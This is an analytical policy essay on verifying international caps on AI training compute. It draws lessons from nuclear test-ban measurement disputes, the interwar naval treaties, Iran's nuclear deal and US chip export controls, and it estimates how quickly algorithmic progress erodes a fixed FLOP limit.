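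The Soviets could not clear themselves by complying, because tests at the limit produce some readings above it. Calibrating with two explosions of known yield at each test site would have settled most of the argument about how the rock there affected the readings. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange the data needed for this, but only on ratification, and senators held up ratification partly because they doubted the measurements. The exchange took place in June 1988. That summer Soviet scientists watched Americans measure a Nevada test with CORRTEX, a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that depends on the yield. CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was under it.

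A new protocol, agreed in June 1990, provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so the United States never used the new equipment to check a Soviet test under the treaty. The US government claimed that CORRTEX, its on-site measurement system, was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought calibrated seismometers could match that.

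Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a ban, but the congressional study supports their technical argument. Both countries went on observing the limit despite the measurement error, but the error gave a government that wanted to distrust its rival a respectable reason to do so. A state that expects accusations whether or not it complies gains less from complying.

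### Estimating someone else's FLOP

Under a compute cap, uncertainty comes from how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose a rival learns that 1,000 H100s spent 30 days on one training run at 16-bit precision. At full speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50% of full speed. The run therefore used between 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the rival can't tell whether it exceeded a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

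The number format also matters, because an H100 works about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI judges that unreported details of this kind could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Chips also repeat work. To save memory, developers often have them discard intermediate results and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the repeated work, but a counter on the chip would include it. Crashes cause a similar discrepancy, because when engineers restart a run from a saved copy, the work done since that copy was saved contributes nothing to the finished model.

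A rival doesn't see work done on undeclared chips, and a developer can also misdescribe what a declared site is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a developer that claims to use 20% of a data centre for training and the rest for serving users, but actually uses the whole site to train one model. A rival that believed the claim would underestimate the run's compute by a factor of five.

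Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They don't consider the details of measurement critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a reporting threshold that leading developers soon far exceed. But under a fixed cap, ambitious states would all stay just below the same limit, so whether they had complied would depend on how compute was measured.

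Epoch AI expects, with 90% confidence, that the true training compute lies within a factor of 3 of its "confident" estimates, 10 of its "likely" ones and 31 of its "speculative" ones. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is "speculative". At 95% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes about 3.7. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a rival relying on "confident" estimates would therefore have to tolerate readings up to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep false accusations at 2.5%. With "likely" estimates, it would have to tolerate readings up to about 1.5 × 10^25. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, reports errors of 5–15% where the FLOP figures are good and 90–150% where the researchers had to infer them from model size. Emissions also depend on hardware and electricity supply, so the comparison is loose. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would presumably do better than Epoch, which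 works from public information.

Much of this error is systematic, and the developer knows which way it goes. If the rival assumes 30% utilisation and the state's engineers achieve 50%, the rival will estimate a run of 1.67 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^24 every time. A nuclear tester could not rely on noise in a foreign seismometer in this way.

Systematic error can also make a compliant state look like a violator. When other information is scarce, Epoch estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. A rival that used this approach on a state with unusually good training methods would repeat the Nevada mistake. If those methods were twice as efficient as those used for the reference models, a legal run of 9.9 × 10^23 would look like an illegal one of about 2 × 10^24.

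Combining estimates reduces uncertainty if their errors are independent. Van der Vink and Paine's formula implies that three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But estimates from chip-hours and from electricity use both require a guess at utilisation, so their errors would tend to be correlated.

A meter in the chip is the nearest equivalent to a measuring cable beside a nuclear bomb. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation behind it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add up the computation they record. This would largely remove the guesswork about utilisation, but only for chips that carry the meter.

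### A credible excuse

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a country could explain away a rare test slightly over the 150-kiloton threshold as a wrong prediction of the bomb's yield, an excuse that was credible because it would often be true. A state training a model can't use this excuse directly, because engineers can track the compute used and stop the run at any time, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion.

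Differences in counting rules offer a better excuse. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and others count two. Under the first convention, a state could report 9.9 × 10^23 for a run that its rival would put at 1.98 × 10^24. A careful treaty would define the unit, but there would still be room for honest disagreement. Suppose a cluster crashes late in a run planned for 9.9 × 10^23 and the engineers have to redo 7% of the work. A chip counter would then read 1.06 × 10^24. A laboratory could reach that total by accident or invent the crash to explain it. The logs might show which happened, if the state handed them over and the rival believed them.

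Drafters could copy the 1976 understanding on nuclear tests and forgive one or two slight breaches a year. This would protect honest states that exceed the limit by accident, but it would also let dishonest ones exceed it deliberately once or twice a year. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a similar risk because they thought that an occasional oversized test would gain the Soviets little and that sustained cheating would show. A single run five percent over a compute cap would probably gain little too, and statistical tests on readings summed over time might expose repeated breaches. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, any unauthorised run beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. That presumption would be absurd if a cluster crash had pushed the run over the limit, and a government that wanted to avoid a crisis would have a good reason to ignore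 it.

### Setting the cap below the danger

If a treaty can't prevent small breaches, its drafters can try to make them harmless by setting the cap well below the level they fear. The Office of Technology Assessment gave similar advice, which was to choose a threshold such that small violations don't fall in a sensitive range. The size of the margin follows from the measurement error. Let L be the cap, D the compute at which models become dangerous and F the factor of uncertainty. To keep false accusations at 2.5%, the rival objects only to readings above F × L. To catch 97.5% of runs at D, it needs D to be F times higher again, so

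D = F² × L.

With a measurement uncertainty factor of two, the cap has to be a quarter of the dangerous level. With a factor of 1.3 it can be about 60% of that level, and with the factor of 3.7 derived from Epoch's best grade it has to be about a fourteenth. If danger began at 10^25 FLOP, the caps would be 2.5 × 10^24, 5.9 × 10^24 and 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively.

A margin solves the measurement problem as long as the rival keeps objecting at the same point. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the test ban to a 55 mph speed limit, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but ticket a driver at over 65. Drivers learn this, and many drive at 60. States could likewise learn to train within the tolerance band. If the rival came to regard that as normal, it would need a new band above the old one, and the effective limit would have risen. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring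 training runs well before they reach the cap, which would make this drift easier to notice at declared sites.

A margin also makes honest states give up every harmless model between L and D, and they will press for a higher cap. No one knows D, and it falls as methods improve, so the margin has to cover efficiency gains as well as measurement error. If efficiency doubled every year, as in the opening example, a fourfold margin would be gone in two years even if no one exceeded the cap.

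## What happened under earlier numerical limits?

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the two sides argued mostly about measurement. Better evidence of how states and companies behave once they know where a limit lies comes from the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and American controls on chip exports since 2022. Navies and chip designers mostly built up to the limits and concentrated on whatever the limits didn't cover. Iran openly exceeded its limits, one step at a time, after the United States had left the deal.

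### Cruisers at 10,000 tons

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to prevent a battleship arms race. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and of aircraft carriers. According to Kansas State University, it also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes.

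Most cruisers built during the First World War had 6-inch guns and displaced well under 8,000 tons. The negotiators set the limit higher largely so that Britain could keep its new Hawkins class, which came close to 10,000 tons. Within a few years, all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. StMU Research Scholars writes that "the ceiling had become the floor." The first American ships of this type, the Pensacola class, carried ten 8-inch guns. Their designers were so anxious not to exceed the limit that the finished ships came out roughly 900 tons under it.

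The treaty's limit on cruisers was only part of the reason for this. It also stopped almost all battleship building for a decade, and Pen and Sword Books notes in its description of a history of these ships that this put more emphasis on large cruisers. Navies that could not build new battleships would probably have wanted bigger cruisers even without the cruiser limit, but the limit explains why so many navies stopped at the same size.

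Some ships exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Japan declared its Myōkō class at 10,000 tons, but the ships displaced about 11,000, and Italy's Zara class was heavier still. The treaty had no inspectors, so each navy relied on the others' declarations. In 1936 an explosion damaged one of the Zaras, the *Gorizia*, and it put into Gibraltar for repairs. British dockyard staff worked out that it was well over the limit, but the British government did not press the matter.

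Other designers made ships too small for the treaty's limits to apply. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one would not count against Japan's carrier allowance. Japan therefore designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons and laid it down in 1929. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of any size, and it also restricted the guns on those of 10,000 tons or less (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Since the *Ryūjō* would now count anyway, Japan gave it a second hangar to carry more aircraft. The addition made the ship top-heavy, and the navy had to send it back to the shipyard within about a year of its completion.

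The London treaty also set separate total tonnages for cruisers with heavy guns and those with guns of about 6 inches or less. According to EBSCO, Japan was allowed 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones. Japan soon used up its heavy allowance, so it built the Mogami class as light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. After the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, it replaced the guns on each ship with ten 8-inch ones. The United States and Britain responded to the Mogamis by building large light cruisers of their own.

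Surface warships of 600 tons or less remained exempt. Japan used the exemption for the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which had three 12.7 cm guns and four torpedo tubes. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* rates them as performing no worse than a second-class destroyer. A newspaper report in Papers Past gave the displacement of one of them, the *Tomozuru*, as 527 tons. On 12 March 1934, sixteen days after her completion, she capsized in heavy seas, and most of her crew of over a hundred died. The weight of her armament had made her unstable. The Japanese navy then reduced the class's armament, added ballast and checked the stability of its other ships.

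### Iran's steps past the 2015 deal

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action eased sanctions on Iran in return for numerical limits on its nuclear programme. Iran could enrich uranium only until the isotope U-235 made up 3.67% of it (weapons-grade uranium is about 90% U-235), and could keep no more than 202.8 kg of this enriched uranium.

While the deal held, Iran stayed near its limits. In 2016 it twice exceeded a separate cap of 130 tonnes on heavy water, each time by less than a tonne. It shipped the surplus abroad and faced no penalty. In March 2019 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confirmed that Iran was keeping its commitments. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* reports that by the end of May the agency had also noted that Iran had installed 33 advanced centrifuges. On one interpretation of the deal, the maximum was 30. According to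 Israel Hayom (2019), the deal allowed up to 30 of these machines after eight and a half years but was unclear about the period before that.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and then restored its sanctions. In May 2019, Iran announced that it would begin to exceed the limits. On 1 July the IAEA measured Iran's stockpile at 205.0 kg, about 1% over the limit. By 19 August it was 241.6 kg, or 19% over, including 25.1 kg enriched to as much as 4.5%. The Iran Primer described these breaches as reversible and too small to make much difference to the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

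Iran announced the breaches itself to press the other signatories for more economic benefits, as Associated Press' *UN atomic watchdog* (2019) reported. It called them "remedial actions", and its ambassador to the IAEA said in June 2020 that Iran would reverse them if the other parties met their obligations (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium*). Iran also argued that the deal allowed a party to stop meeting its commitments when others broke theirs. Iran meant the American withdrawal to have consequences, so it wanted its steps noticed, unlike a state that passes off small breaches as accidents.

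| Date | Iran's step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 202.8 kg; enrichment passes 3.67% | European governments urge Iran to reverse course |
| January 2020 | Iran drops its remaining limits on centrifuges | Britain, France and Germany open the deal's dispute procedure but do not take it to the Security Council |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | European criticism; talks on restoring the deal begin in April |
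| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | The talks continue |
| June 2025 | About 440 kg enriched to 60% | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites; UN sanctions return in September |

The percentages are a poor guide to how much work each of these steps took, because enrichment gets easier as it goes on. Each stage removes unwanted material and leaves less to process. By the time uranium reaches 3.67%, the centrifuges have done more than half the work needed for weapons-grade material, and by 60% they have done almost all of it. But Iran had little uranium at 60% at first. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that in mid-2021 Iran's total stockpile was nearly 16 times the limit but included only 2.4 kg at 60%.

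For years, European governments criticised Iran for these steps but did not restore the sanctions they had lifted, because they still hoped to save the deal. The United States was willing to punish Iran, but it had already reimposed most of its own sanctions. When it tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that a country that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures.

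Israel was less tolerant of Iran's steps. An explosion wrecked part of the Natanz enrichment plant in July 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist that November, and a blackout hit Natanz in April 2021. Most observers attributed all three to Israel. Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20%, and two days after the blackout the government announced enrichment to 60%. The covert attacks destroyed equipment but also gave Iran a reason to take its next steps sooner.

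Maass's account of why rivals accept small losses would explain why toleration ended in 2025, because two of the conditions had changed. Retaliation had become less risky for Israel, which in 2024 had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. Accepting another step had also become more dangerous, because Iran's uranium enriched to 60% would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

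The deal let any remaining party restore the UN sanctions without a veto, but only until October 2025. With that deadline approaching, Britain, France and Germany began the process in August, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China called this invalid. Neither the sanctions nor the bombing restored the old limits. After the bombing, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

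Iran's case is therefore poor evidence that small breaches erode a limit both sides still want, because Iran largely kept to its limits while it was receiving the promised benefits and abandoned them after one of the main parties had withdrawn. It is better evidence of what happens once breaches begin. Governments let the early ones pass because each was small, and six years later they faced a problem that bombing did not fully solve.

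### Chips built under the export rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

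Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. For China, the company made the A800, which cut the data exchange rate to 400 GB/s but kept the same processing performance. Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" (TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*). It then modified the far more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to work around the slower connections.

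A year later, the department restricted these chips too, as TweakTown's *US government restricts NVIDIA H800, A800 AI GPUs to China* reported. The new rule dropped the data-exchange test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped it avoid the restrictions. The rule covered every data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones depending on their performance density (performance per square millimetre of chip). The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small chips.

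Within weeks Nvidia had three new chips for China, each of which fit under a different part of the rule. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists their specifications.

| Rule | Relevant limit | Chip | Its specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Data exchange of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Performance of 2,400, if density is at least 1.6 | H20 | Performance 2,368; density 2.9 |
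| October 2023 | Density of 3.2, if performance is at least 1,600 | L20 | Density 3.13; performance 1,912 |
| October 2023 | Performance of 1,600, if density is at least 3.2 | L2 | Performance 1,544; density 5.2 |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, as reported | RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 GB/s, as reported |

The H20 was 1.3% below its limit, the L20 2.2% and the L2 3.5%. The new rule still achieved a good deal, since the H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's processing performance. But it didn't limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and the H20's was 4.0 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's. Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model, because producing each word requires reading much of the model from memory. The H20 was therefore strong for inference despite being weak for training.

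Limiting each chip's performance did little to restrict what a buyer could do with thousands of them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, awaiting export to Chinese companies. It also argued that Chinese buyers were probably breaking a separate rule against using such chips in large supercomputers, and that at least one had already used them in a training facility.

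In April 2025 the US government began requiring an export licence for the H20 and for chips with comparable memory or connection speeds. Nvidia's next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used slower graphics memory instead of the H20's high-bandwidth memory, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, described it as an inference chip meant to comply with the controls. Reuters put the chip's memory bandwidth 2 GB/s below the new limit, a margin of about 0.14%.

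From mid-2025, politics mattered more than chip specifications. The US government reversed itself and approved sales of the H20 to China, but by November the Chinese government was objecting to its use, as S&P Global (2025) reported. Chinese regulators had also told companies not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia lobbied for looser limits, and a company that can persuade the regulator to loosen limits has less need to design chips to fit them. The B30A, a more powerful chip that Nvidia proposed to sell, would have exceeded the existing thresholds more than 18 times over, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*.

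The rule that followed in January 2026 set much higher limits. According to the hardware site 3DTested, exporters could apply for licences for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This time the regulator had set the performance limit just above an existing product, AMD's MI325X, which has a performance of about 20,900 and was one of the chips the department meant to allow. A licence also required that the chip be readily available in the United States, and the rule capped shipments to China relative to American sales. Those conditions effectively ruled out special models for China, which chipmakers had used to stay under the limit for the previous three years.

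### Which limits restrained what they were meant to?

The naval treaty's limit on battleships worked for over a decade, but its limit on cruisers was much less effective. A battleship's power depended heavily on its size, and the treaty capped both the size of each battleship and the total for each navy. Until 1930, it capped only the size of each cruiser, not the total. A compute cap that applies to each training run but not to the number of runs has the same weakness if a state can usefully combine the results.

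Uranium limits were harder to get around because the quantity they capped was closely tied to the danger. A bomb needs a certain amount of highly enriched uranium, and no design can make one from 202.8 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% without enriching it further. Iran could improve its centrifuges while it complied, which would shorten the time it later needed to make a bomb, but it could not build up more material without visibly exceeding the limit. Limits on FLOP are more like limits on ship tonnage or chip performance, because better design can get more capability from the same number.

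The 2022 chip rules failed at first because they restricted only chips that exceeded two limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one specification and chose the less valuable one. The 2023 rule reduced the processing power of the chips Nvidia could sell, and the company shifted its effort to memory. The Commerce Department could rewrite its own rule after a year, an advantage that the parties to a treaty would lack. The naval powers took eight years to count small carriers and set totals for cruisers, and all of the main ones had to agree. Under a compute cap, the state that had gained most from a loophole would have to consent to closing it.

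Nvidia's behaviour is also easier to explain than a state's would be. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and lost sales for every point of performance it gave up, so it made commercial sense to design them to within 2% of the limit. A state under a compute cap would have to weigh its rival's reaction as well.

### Do AI developers already stop just below a threshold?

If companies were avoiding the thresholds in existing AI laws, their training runs should bunch. Bunching is an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a line, compared with what the rest of the distribution would lead one to expect. Economists look for it in tax data, where people sometimes report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. They fit a smooth curve to the cases away from the line and use it to predict how many should fall just below. If the curve predicts N and the data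 show n, the excess is

b = (n − N) / N.

If a curve predicted ten training runs between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and there were sixteen, b would be 0.6. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there should also be fewer runs than predicted just above it.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI training compute. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe several ways a company might stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including distilling a small model from a large one and spreading the training over many devices to make it hard to measure. They call this "FLOP-gaming" but present it as a hypothesis, and they note that there is little documentation so far of companies exploiting the AI Act's gaps.

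The best public data come from Epoch AI, which by about mid-2025 had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently place there. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold, where avoidance should have left a gap. This is only weak evidence against bunching. All six came out before the EU's duties applied in August 2025. For one of them, Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements implied about 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed a predecessor trained at that level. The list of 33 also excludes models below the threshold, so it can't be used to count those that stopped just short.

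Epoch AI's wider database includes smaller models, but even its best estimates, with their factor-of-3 error, are too rough for this purpose. Suppose that twenty developers each trained a model with exactly 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and that nine in ten of Epoch's estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true figure. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only two or three of the twenty models would appear between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and about half would appear above the line, so the bunching would be almost invisible in the data. Estimates based on benchmark scores are probably no better, since in Epoch's own checks they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

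Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether developers stayed below a threshold to avoid regulation or because of cost. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) observed that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million, so he expected the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cover more developers than regulators anticipated. A developer with a budget of $10 million might well have stopped near that threshold even if the AI Act had not existed. Models also become scarcer towards the frontier in any year. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a few very large runs and many smaller ones, so any threshold near the top will have more models below it than above.

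Researchers could test whether budgets or the law explain the cluster of training runs near 10^25 FLOP by tracking it over several years. A given budget buys more FLOP as chips get cheaper, so the cluster should move upwards if budgets cause it, but stay at 10^25 if the law does. The test would need accurate compute figures from developers on both sides of the threshold, and developers below it have the least reason to publish them.

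Large developers seem to have little financial motive to avoid the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which is small compared with a training run costing over $10 million, though the duties for the largest models may well cost more. Companies are also still crossing the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The European Commission lists the threshold as under review, so it could change after a company has arranged its training around it.

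Even less evidence is available for 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. The first model Epoch estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected that about 30 models would be above it by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on how the industry developed. It estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI), so at least one developer has gone far past the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the threshold also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many public estimates cover mainly the first large training run, so a model recorded just under 10^26 could exceed the legal threshold.

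GPT-5 shows how easily a commercial decision could be mistaken for an attempt to stay below a 10^26 FLOP threshold. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a simpler explanation that doesn't involve regulation: OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model quickly, and extra post-training on a smaller model was the fastest way to do that.

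## How much capability can be gained without more training compute?

A compute cap does not prevent gains like GPT-5's over GPT-4.5, so how long it remains a useful limit on capability depends on how fast such gains come.

Let C be the compute of a training run, g the factor by which methods improve in a year, and t the number of years since a chosen date. Effective compute is then

E = C × g^t.

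With g = 3, a state that trains right up to a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. To keep E at its original level, the treaty would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 by the end of the second year. With g = 10, it would have to lower the cap to 10^22, and Scher and colleagues would leave runs below that level without any oversight.

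| Yearly gain (g) | Worth of a 10^24 run after two years | Cap that would hold E at 10^24 after two years | Years until a 10^24 run is worth 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^22 | 1.0 |

Each of these values of g has some support, though not equally good support.

### How fast do methods improve?

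The figure of 3 comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.83 a year. Their data stop in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists it alongside two similar figures: a guess of about 4 a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, and about 3 from a study that tracked the falling price of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

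Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another method. They put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks, then assumed that

capability = k × log C + b.

Here k is how much a developer gains from more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

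The estimate of g is uncertain because of k. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give about 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

The rise in b is less sensitive to this problem and may be the more useful number for a treaty. It implies that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, or somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, if compute were held fixed. With compute growing, the frontier has gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, a state held to a fixed cap would take a little under two years to make the same gain.

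The figure of 10 is a rumour about what happens inside AI companies. Davidson (2026) mentions it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and guesses at how the companies calculate it, but has no data from them.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All of these estimates treat g as the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

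That is far from the 22,000-fold total gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to gains that grow with the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the compute budgets of 2023 makes the transformer about 350 times more efficient. Combining all the gains, they get a total of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20.

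Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything else after 2023. But if they are even roughly right, some of the progress that others measured came from using the same algorithm in bigger and bigger runs, and a fixed cap on training compute would end that source of progress.

A cap on training compute would not take away the efficiency gains already made, but it would affect how they grow. Gundlach and colleagues put the training budget of a notable model in 2023 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 is 77 times higher. One of their examples is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Ever larger models of this type seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A state under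 a cap could get that twofold gain only once, by switching from ordinary transformers to mixture-of-experts models.

Davidson thinks the correction is small if progress is measured from year to year rather than from a distant starting point. He considers whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, which raises the same problem because compute doesn't grow. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have roughly tripled. With only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. After two years under a cap of 10^24, tripling each year would raise E to about 9 × 10^24, while a yearly gain of 2.5 would raise it to about 6 × 10^24. Either would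 be a serious problem for a treaty meant to hold E at 10^24.

### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that seem to point to much faster gains. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare models by log-perplexity, another name for loss. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means that p was typically about 40%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

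OpenAI measured its models' loss, before any post-training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

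None of this gives g, because loss depends on E, which can rise through better methods or more FLOP, and the METR plot shows only loss and release date. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw reconstructed this from public remarks and doesn't claim to be sure of it. If it is right, the steep line reflects both extra compute and a backlog of ideas, and neither source of improvement would continue under a cap.

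The step from loss to E is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues report that loss falls roughly as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.09 and 0.15 depending on the set-up. Cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 3.3 times the effective compute with an exponent of 0.15, and about 7 times with 0.093. Suppose a loss of 0.5 is unavoidable, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will write next. Then even the exponent of 0.15 requires a factor of 21. (The 0.5 is invented, to show how much the result depends on it.) Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, growth in FLOP alone would account for the whole factor of 21 in under two years, leaving none of it to attribute to better methods.

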